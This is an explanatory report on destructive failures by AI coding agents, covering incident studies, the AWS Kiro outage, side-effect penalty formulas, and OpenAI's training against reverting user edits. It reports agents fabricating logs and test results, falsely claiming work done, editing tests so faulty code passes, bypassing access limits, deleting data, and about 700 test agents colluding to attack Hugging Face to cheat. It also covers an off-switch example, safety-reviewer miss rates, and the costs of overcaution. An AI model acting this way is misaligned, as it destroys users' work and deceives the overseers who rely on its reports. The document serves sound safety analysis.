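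In reports that mention the agent's reaction, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21 percent recognised the harm and apologised, and 11 percent gave a false account, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps. By contrast, 83 percent of users saw the damage immediately.

Of the cases with known outcomes, 40 percent involved a permanent loss (23 percent total, 17 percent partial). Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to fix. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered their data, so their stories may make recovery look more likely than it is. But somebody who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to report the incident, so the share of permanent losses among all accidents is probably lower than 40 percent.

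### 547 failures in everyday programming

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, narrowing the set to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them. Al Hasan and Biswas also screened 68,816 academic papers, of which 185 were relevant, to compare what researchers study with what users report.

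The failures fall into 33 categories, and one failure can belong to several. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 221 cases, carried out a destructive operation in 134, and got around a limit on their access in 100. In 89 cases, they lost track of earlier instructions or of the project's state. They also claimed to have done work they had not done (86 cases) or fabricated evidence such as logs (53 cases).

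None of the 185 papers covered destructive operations. Ten covered copyright violations, which appeared in only one of the 547 failures. Much of this research dates from when models only suggested code, and the search ended in December 2025, so it missed newer work such as AutoElicit.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 failures as high in severity and 150 as critical. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that did not work. They also rated the $2,400 cloud bill described earlier as critical, so the rating does not always indicate the loss of a database.

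Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for more than 65 percent of the failures. Both require an agent to change a system, often in parts that it has not examined. Agents that could not fix a bug often changed something else or claimed success instead of stopping. About two thirds of the failures in each of these two kinds of task were of high or critical severity. Only 46 failures involved documentation and 18 involved optimisation. This difference may just reflect that people ask agents to fix bugs much more often than to write documentation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate the risk of any one task.

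### How often does this happen?

Of the 16,586 issues, 547 (3.3 percent) described a safety failure. This figure doesn't measure how often sessions go wrong, because people report an agent that wiped a drive but not one that tidied a folder correctly. Neither study has a count of harmless sessions, so neither can give a rate. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a close reading of 30 public incidents with coding agents, acknowledges the same limit.

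Public reports also miss much of the harm because companies often fix mistakes internally and some users never notice a loss. Published reports can also be inaccurate. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available and corrected 76, usually changing a number, date or model name. Two more conflicted with their sources, including the report about the lost Swedish television season.

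The number of reports is growing fast, but this does not show that agents have become more dangerous, because their use has grown too. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for replication, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects that use coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

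The best available set of sessions for estimating how often these harms occur comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. A language model searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample to be genuine.

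In 90.5 percent of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. The agent damaged the code or another system in 1,372 episodes, or one for every 15 sessions. About three quarters of these affected the code or the task at hand, and many of those were ordinary bugs, such as a program that no longer built. The remaining 330 or so, one for every 62 sessions, affected things like a live website, a Git branch or an outside service.

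Only 11 episodes, about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. In others, agents published a release without confirmation or downgraded important packages.

This last figure is only a rough guide, because it rests on eleven cases and the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in just 64 percent of a test sample. The study also counts only damage that a developer complained about in the conversation. Its public projects may not resemble companies where agents hold production credentials and a mistake could do far more damage.

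Serious damage could be rare in any one session and still be much more common than public reports suggest. Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code covers a sample of about 400,000 sessions over seven months. If one session in 1,900 caused damage that was hard to reverse, that sample alone would contain about 210 such cases. Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code in two years, including reports of weaknesses that had harmed nobody.

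How people work with agents seems to matter too. In the terminal, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, 41 percent of damaging episodes affected something other than the code or the task at hand, compared with 16 percent in code editors. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so the way of working may not explain the whole difference.

Controlled tests also give rates, but only for the tasks their designers chose. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of file-management tasks. In system tasks, agents made unrequested changes to the working environment, such as installing extra packages, in up to 53 percent of runs. These are the worst results, and many of the changes would be easy to undo.

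### Is the model, the harness or the user at fault?

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and allowed each report to have several.

| Source of the cause | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions ignored or lost (56), planted instructions followed (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
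| User | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80), prompts that did not show what a command would do (31) |

These counts add up to 491, or 1.7 for the average report, because one report can count in several rows, so they are not shares of the blame. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` without marking the symbol as an ordinary character, so the shell interpreted it as the user's home folder. The model wrote the wrong command. If the harness had also let the command through because it looked harmless, and the user had turned off approvals, the case would have counted in all three rows.

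The harness has the highest count partly because of how the researchers collected and counted the reports. Many came from pages where people report faults in harnesses, and the 290 include weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. "Cause" also has a different meaning in different rows, since a harness is often listed for failing to prevent what a model did.

Al Hasan and Biswas's sample has the opposite bias, toward failures caused by models. They excluded six agent frameworks because most of the issues about them concerned tools and usage, not the models. The most common contributing factor in their study, present in 244 of the 547 failures, was that a model didn't give an instruction enough weight. For example, a model may focus on rewriting some code and ignore the condition that it must not touch the database. In 15 cases, they also tried to separate the model's role from that of the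 program around it. They attributed nine to the model and six to the program, but describe this result as preliminary.

Blaming the user raises similar difficulties. Of the 105 reports in that row, 80 involved users who had let actions run without approval. Zhong and colleagues explain that approving each action can mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session, many of which contain little useful information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, even experienced developers had trouble distinguishing rules that the software enforced from instructions that the model was merely supposed to follow. A user who confuses the two has made a mistake, but the product has also failed to make the difference clear.

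Neither study treats infrastructure, such as a database or cloud account, as a separate cause. Wang and colleagues tested its role by rebuilding reported incidents offline in two versions with the same task, one with the hazard blamed in the report and one without it. In their reconstruction of the Replit case, the agent has to fix a search function during a code freeze. In the hazardous version, the project's tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. Current models did this in about half the runs. In the other version, the tests use a temporary database, and none of the 15 runs harmed the production one.

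Across 108 reconstructions, including some with attackers, five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. The low rate without the hazard is less surprising because the researchers designed those versions so that even a reckless agent should not cause the harm. It is more informative that the agents avoided the harm in most runs with the hazard. A hazard such as a shared database makes an accident possible, and the agent's choices determine whether it happens.

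The researchers also classified 72 incidents that had caused real harm outside tests and demonstrations. Of these, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes across the 72 were acting on the wrong target (23) and using powerful permissions without a check that a human process would normally require (21).

### The outage that Amazon blamed on a user

In December 2025, part of AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went offline. The Financial Times reported in early 2026 that the outage had lasted 13 hours and had involved Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* recounts that, according to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one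 of them called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role, meaning a set of permissions, had been misconfigured, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It also said the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about it. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default.

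Both accounts of the cause can be true. Excessive permissions explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a smaller repair or made the same mistake. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in attributing the deletion to something else. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Gizmodo reports that Amazon's engineers resented pressure to use Kiro instead of rival products. Amazon has not published its internal report, so outsiders cannot tell whether deleting the environment was a reasonable choice given the information the agent had.

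Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. This protects against mistakes by engineers and agents, so it was sensible whichever account is right.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website and app. Nolan (2026) writes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that its cause was unrelated. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. If that is true, a single failure can involve both AI error and human error, because people miss the AI's mistakes when they stop checking a tool that usually works.

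### Would a person have made the same mistake?

People deleted production databases long before agents could. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an accident at the company, which hosts programming projects. Its main database had stopped copying itself to a standby server, and to restart the copying, an engineer had to empty a folder on the standby server. At about 11:30 p.m. UTC, they began emptying the same folder on the main server instead. They stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted.

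The nightly backups had also failed because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the mail server had rejected the emails that would have warned the staff. GitLab had not enabled another kind of snapshot for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were sufficient. It restored a copy that an engineer had happened to make for a test six hours earlier. The website was offline for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

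The GitLab accident supports the view that agents' accidents are ordinary engineering failures. The GitLab engineer was fixing an earlier fault and mistook one system for another, as Grigorev's and Crane's agents later did. GitLab's planned remedies were ordinary too: making it more obvious which server an engineer was using, testing backups automatically and putting one person in charge of them. Grigorev made similar improvements nine years later. A company that had already taken these precautions against human error would have been better protected from its agents' mistakes.

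Computers delete files just as quickly for people as for agents, and GitLab's engineer could not stop the command in time either, so speed is a weaker reason than it first appears to treat agents as a new kind of risk. But agents leave shorter gaps between decisions. A person who has to look for a password, read a manual and type out a command has several chances to reconsider.

Scale makes a bigger difference. One engineer's bad habit usually affects one company, but millions of people use the same few models, so the same mistake can recur in many places. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which Anthropic's agent Cowork deleted iCloud placeholders, the local stand-ins for files stored online. At least four of the five models in their main test repeated the mistake.

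Many agents can also run at once. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in tests of their hacking ability, and some received an impossible task. According to an outside investigation that Wang and colleagues summarise, about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through a channel that nobody had assigned to them. Over a weekend, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for a way to cheat on their tests. This was not an honest mistake like the deletion at GitLab, but no human employer has had so many employees join such a scheme so quickly.

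Zhong and colleagues also found 76 reports in which the agent pursued the wrong goal altogether. Some agents deleted files they were supposed to archive or rename, and others changed a test so that faulty code would pass. Confusing two similar servers is a familiar human mistake, so GitLab could make its servers easier to tell apart. Clearer labels would not stop an agent that has found the right folder but misunderstood what to do with it.

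The most important difference may be that agents' reports are unreliable, which delays repairs. GitLab's engineer stopped the command, and the staff immediately looked for backups and asked colleagues for help. Agents often fail to notice the damage or describe it wrongly. In Tang and colleagues' study, the agent misreported its own work in 22.6 percent of episodes, usually by claiming success too early. People hide mistakes too, and hidden mistakes rarely lead to a public postmortem, so GitLab's frankness may not be typical.

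Nobody has counted how often engineers damage production systems in an ordinary working session, so the available figures cannot show whether agents do it more often. The closest comparison Nolan cites comes from CodeRabbit, a code-review company, which examined 470 sets of proposed changes to open-source software. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in code written by people. That comparison covers code submitted for review but not the commands an agent runs while writing it.

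## Why can training not anticipate every harm?

Training adjusts a model on examples and graded attempts before release, so it can only use situations that developers have collected or invented. GitLab could guard against a repeat of its accident because it knew which two servers its engineer had confused. To do the same through training, a company whose model serves millions of users would have to know in advance about every pair of servers, folders or customer lists that an agent might confuse.

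The argument that training cannot anticipate every harm combines five claims, some much stronger than others: agents lack facts about the systems they work on, users don't state most of what they want, nobody can always predict what a command will do, tests miss rare failures, and systems change after training ends.

### Facts that no training example contains

Whether a command does harm often depends on a fact about one particular system. For example, `git push origin --delete redesign` deletes the branch `redesign` from a shared server. This is routine cleanup if the branch belongs to the user and its contents are already in the main version. If it belongs to a colleague, the command may delete the only shared copy of their work. A model can learn in training that deleting branches is risky, but it cannot learn who owns `redesign`, because that branch did not exist during training.

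Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, suggests that such local details strongly affect how agents behave. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, and the agents had instructions to ask instead of guessing. For example, "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" becomes ambiguous if Alice sent two such emails. Agents changed something without asking in 10.6 percent of runs when the item stood largely alone, and in 76.1 percent when it was part of a thread, a recurring series or a similar structure. Only eight ambiguous tasks were of the second kind, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is large.

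An agent does not have to know a fact in advance if it can look it up. Git records who made each commit, so an agent can check a branch's history before deleting it. The claim that training cannot anticipate every harm is strongest when the agent has no way to look up the fact. For example, Crane's token did not show that it could delete storage volumes, and Crane himself did not know.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that an agent can cause side effects even when its objectives match the user's, because its knowledge is incomplete.

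### Wishes that nobody states

Users cannot list everything an agent should leave unchanged. Someone who asks an agent to rename a database column, for example, does not add that the website should stay online, the other columns should keep their contents and the backups should survive.

AI researchers met a version of this difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, one for an object's colour after painting and one for its position after moving. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged,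 but M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules. For a hundred actions and a thousand properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this as the frame problem in 1969.

Researchers have largely solved the technical version of the frame problem by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Determining which changes are relevant is harder. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too, even though nobody mentioned a spoon. Similarly, an agent that moves a folder may break a nightly backup job that looks for the folder in its old location.

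A related difficulty, the qualification problem, is that no one can list every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always think of another condition. Similarly, deleting old backups is safe only if newer ones exist, are complete and can be restored, and if no law requires the company to keep the old ones.

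McCarthy's solution lets a program conclude that the boat will work unless the known facts imply an obstacle. That conclusion is safe in a puzzle, whose text contains all the relevant facts. McCarthy considers it only a conjecture in real life, and he notes that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applies the same concern to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn as much numerical reward as possible. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, the reward implicitly makes it indifferent to the rest of the room, so it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption.

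This claim is weaker for language models than for the robot. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, so nobody has to tell it that people value their wedding photos. The remaining difficulty is wishes that are specific to a person or company. In one of the office tasks, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent exceeds the request if it also comments on the linked internal ticket. In another, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 o'clock, which does not authorise it to send new invitations to outside partners.

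Across all the tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs. That figure includes changes that some users would welcome, such as updating the ticket, which a good human assistant might well do. When three people reviewed a sample of the changes, they could not reach a majority on some of them. Training cannot settle such cases in general because users disagree about whether a given change is a favour or a side effect.

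### Can a measure of impact replace the missing list?

If nobody can list everything that must stay the same, a designer could instead penalise the agent for changing too much of anything. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls for "a general heuristic against causing side effects", and researchers have proposed several formulas for one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of r − β·d at each step. Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world:

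d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states and |S| is their number. The actual state is s, the baseline state is s′, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) is how easily the agent could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (it never could) to 1 (it certainly could). Because the formula takes the larger of the difference and zero, the agent is penalized for making states harder to reach but not rewarded or penalized for making them easier to reach.

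Suppose a tiny computer has ten possible states, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. Deleting the only copy of a file puts four of them out of reach, so d is 0.4. If β is 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.4, or two points, and the agent will not delete the file to gain one point on its task. If the agent could restore the file from another copy, all ten states would still be within reach and the penalty would be zero.

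The baseline used to measure side effects changes how an agent behaves. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test set in a sushi restaurant, agents took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. Some agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt and then put it back to break, because it would have broken without them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

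Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its task. They call this attainable utility preservation:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for another goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Scale(s) is the sum of these values if the agent does nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

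For example, suppose there are three other goals, worth 4, 5 and 1 if the agent does nothing and 2, 5 and 2 if it deletes a folder. The penalty is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 10. If λ is 0.5, this reduces the reward for the deletion by 0.5 × 3/10 = 0.15. A deletion that earns 1 point is then worth 0.85, so the agent will prefer to move the folder to an archive if that earns 0.9 and has no penalty.

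The other goals do not have to resemble anything people want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, because most goals become harder to achieve after serious damage. But the simplest version of the method failed when the harm was delayed. In one test, the agent could disable its own off switch. One step later, it would still be running whether or not it had disabled the switch, and if it had not, it could still do so. The formula therefore gave a penalty of 1, while comparing the result with an actual shutdown would have given about 250. An agent that schedules a deletion for midnight poses the same problem, because a second later it could still cancel the job.

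These measures are hard to apply to a real computer. A thousand bits of storage have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form of relative reachability is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world. The exact form also needs a simulator that predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing. Nobody has such a simulator for a cloud provider's servers, let alone for the people who receive an agent's emails.

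Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave a website offline. The basic penalty formula also gives every state the same weight, although losing a scratch file matters less than losing a medical record. Somebody could supply weights or have the agent learn them from people, but that brings back much of the work the formula was supposed to avoid. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers such as smaller models, so the protection depends on what those overseers detect.

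### Commands that could do almost anything

A short command can start a program of any length, and the same line can have very different effects. For example, the line `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` in a script empties the folder whose name `BUILD_DIR` holds. But if nothing has set `BUILD_DIR`, the line becomes `rm -rf /*` and deletes everything on the computer that the user has permission to delete.

No checker can catch all such cases. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a certain file, it could also be used to tell whether any program P finishes. A second program could run P where P cannot touch the file, and then delete the file. This second program would delete the file only if P finishes,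 so the checker's answer would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about most programs and return "unsure" for the rest. It can also block every program it cannot classify, though this will block some harmless ones. Most commands that agents run have predictable effects. When a command does something the agent did not predict, the reason is usually simpler: the agent never opened the script, the script downloaded something, or a setting elsewhere had changed.

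An agent also does not have to predict a command's effects if it can run the command and inspect the result before it becomes permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that shows the agent what each command changed and holds back the changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task. This approach works for local files, but not for a payment or an email.

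Opaque commands are a weak argument against training in particular, because people cannot predict all of their effects either. Training could also make an agent more likely to read a script before running it.

### How many clean tests show that a harm is rare?

Developers can test an agent before release, but rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose an agent causes harm with probability p each time it takes a certain kind of action, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, developers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

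(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Trials without harm | Upper limit on the rate | Harms in 100 million actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

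The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Among the public coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, about one in 1,900 caused damage that was hard to reverse. To show that a new model causes such damage less often, a developer would need about 5,700 similar sessions without any such damage.

Real tests do not meet the formula's assumptions, and this is a greater difficulty than the number of trials. Three million one-minute trials would take one machine almost six years, but a thousand machines could finish them in about two days.

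Trials are not independent, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation. If a developer runs 100 scenarios ten times each and each scenario gives the same result every time, the 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 100. The upper limit is then 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* draws its 201 tasks from 47 templates, so it bases its margins of error on the templates rather than the individual tasks. Failures in actual use can cluster in the same way. A hundred harms in 100 million actions might all happen on one afternoon, after a popular program changes the meaning of a command.

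Trials are also not representative of real use. Test systems are usually tidier than a company's real ones and rarely contain forgotten credentials. Yue's small test inbox, for example, never triggered the problem that her real inbox did. Developers fix the failures they find, so passing the same tests again is little evidence that no others remain.

Developers can learn more from a test if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability of a bad response to each test query, even when that probability is tiny, and examines how the highest probability rises with the number of queries.

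Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a bad response once in 1,000,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from six to four. The method assumes it falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. That gives about 2.7 zeros for the worst of 10,000 queries, or one bad response in 460 attempts, and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or one in 60. In practice, the researchers fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in their test set.

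They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can warn a developer about a failure before it happens.

However, Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users start asking for different things. Their queries also needed only a single response, while an agent's session may involve hundreds of steps. The method could reveal that an agent is close to deleting the wrong folder in a kind of project that the tests covered, but not in a kind they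 left out.

### What changes after training?

The systems around a model can change while the model stays the same between updates. A company may connect its payroll system the week after a model's release, or an administrator may give an existing token more permissions. Railway's new 48-hour delay makes the command that deleted Crane's database much less dangerous. A provider could also remove such a delay, and an agent that had learned to rely on it would then cause permanent damage with the same command.

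Permissions can also stay in effect after the task that required them is finished. Zhong and colleagues collected a report from a Cursor user who turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

Amodei and colleagues call the general problem distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those in its training. In their example, a robot's methods for cleaning an office might be dangerous in a factory. An agent's success can cause such a shift, because people give more valuable work to an agent that has performed well. A model that makes fewer mistakes may therefore end up working where each mistake does more harm.

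Developers can narrow the gap by releasing new models often, and an agent can read a tool's current documentation. But documentation describes what a tool does, not what a particular company has connected to it.

### Could training teach general care instead?

The best reply to these claims is that people cannot list every possible harm either, yet sensible new employees rarely destroy a company's records, even though they have never seen its servers and nobody has told them what must stay the same. They avoid most disasters through a few habits: they find out who owns something and make a copy before deleting it, choose reversible steps, and ask before doing anything irreversible.

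An agent with these habits would not need training examples of each harm. It would look up missing facts instead of guessing, and leave alone whatever the user had not mentioned. It would read an unfamiliar script before running it, or run it on a copy of the data. These habits would also apply to tools released after its training, and would make failures less likely in situations nobody had tested.

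There are good reasons to expect such habits to carry over. Amodei and colleagues note that side effects are often more alike than the tasks that cause them. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. They suggest that an agent could learn what to avoid across many tasks and apply it to new ones. Krakovna and colleagues were less sure that an agent could learn a general rule from human oversight. They thought it would depend on how varied the training situations were and how well the agent could generalise from them. Today's language models generalise much better than the small agents in those experiments, so the case for expecting this is stronger now than it was in 2018.

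General care works only if the agent notices when care is needed. In the ambiguous office tasks, the models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs, even though they were instructed to ask. The most careful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still did so in 20 percent. Newer models may do better, but a rule about asking when unsure cannot help an agent that has seen only one of two matching emails and so does not detect the ambiguity.

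The agent also has to judge whether the user has already agreed to an action. Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate model to make this judgement, and in a test it failed to block 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) might not intend to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

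Even a careful agent needs someone available to answer its questions and a system that shows who owns a resource or what a token can do. Checking must also be safe. It usually is, but a one-time link may stop working as soon as anyone opens it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where reading something can permanently prevent a change they need to make later.

Training an agent to be careful in general does not remove the problem of rare events either. A developer who says that an agent "always asks before deleting" still has to show how often it fails to ask, and the same arithmetic applies to that failure rate.

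Too much caution makes agents less useful. In a trial with three models on 115 of the office tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that asked about everything would make no unauthorised changes but would be almost useless. The effect was extreme in the grid-world experiments, where the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal when Turner and colleagues set λ above 1.

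In Anthropic's figures, the version of its reviewer that caught more overeager actions also stopped more ordinary ones. The first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary ones. When a slower second stage rechecked what the filter had stopped, the reviewer missed 17 percent of the overeager actions but stopped only 0.4 percent of the ordinary ones. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the quick filter alone would cause about 17 interruptions, compared with about one for the full system. People who are interrupted often may turn the protection off, as the Cursor user did, which leaves them less protected than a milder rule would have.

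Stopping can also do direct damage. An agent that pauses to ask a question while moving a database may leave customers unable to order, and one that refuses to delete a password from a public page leaves it there for strangers to copy. A careful agent therefore needs to know when delay is more dangerous than acting, which again depends on the specific situation.

### Preventing most harms

The five claims support the conclusion that training cannot anticipate every harm, but not the much stronger conclusion that it prevents none. If training reduced the rate of some harm from one in 10,000 actions to one in a million, 100 million actions would cause 100 harms instead of 10,000. Training would have prevented 99 percent of the harms, even though no one had foreseen the remaining 100.

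Differences between models also suggest that agents can make fewer unwanted changes without completing fewer tasks. In the office tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal about equally often, in 87.6 and 88.1 percent of runs respectively, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

The number of remaining harms does not show how serious they are. A hundred overwritten scratch files would hardly matter, but deleting a hospital's only copy of its patient records would be a disaster even if an agent did it only once in 100 million actions.

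## How far do training and testing before release reduce the harm?

OpenAI has trained its coding models to avoid one kind of accidental data loss since at least November 2025, and it publishes their scores on a test of this. The scores rose considerably over the following months, but in July 2026 a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted users' home folders through a mistake that the test does not measure.

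### Training an agent not to undo its user's work

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. Suppose an agent is rewriting a shop's checkout page while the user corrects a price in the same file. The agent finds a line it did not write, mistakes it for an error and restores the last committed version, which erases the user's uncommitted correction.

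OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on how the company trained and tested the model, describes reinforcement learning in which a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's own. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also built a test, scored up to a perfect 1, of whether a model preserves such edits and avoids destructive actions.

| Model | Date of its system card | Avoidance score |
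|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90, later 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives the first four scores, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the next three, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the last score and the revised figure for GPT-5.5. If a score is the share of tests that a model passed, failures fell by nearly two thirds, from 34 percent for GPT-5-Codex to 12 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. The test is designed to include conflicting changes, so agents should fail much less often in ordinary sessions.

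It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which received the training, scored only 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI trained in the same way, but OpenAI also added instructions to its terminal program telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later wrote that it had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting of this kind. A few sentences of instructions may therefore account for much of the 0.88 score.

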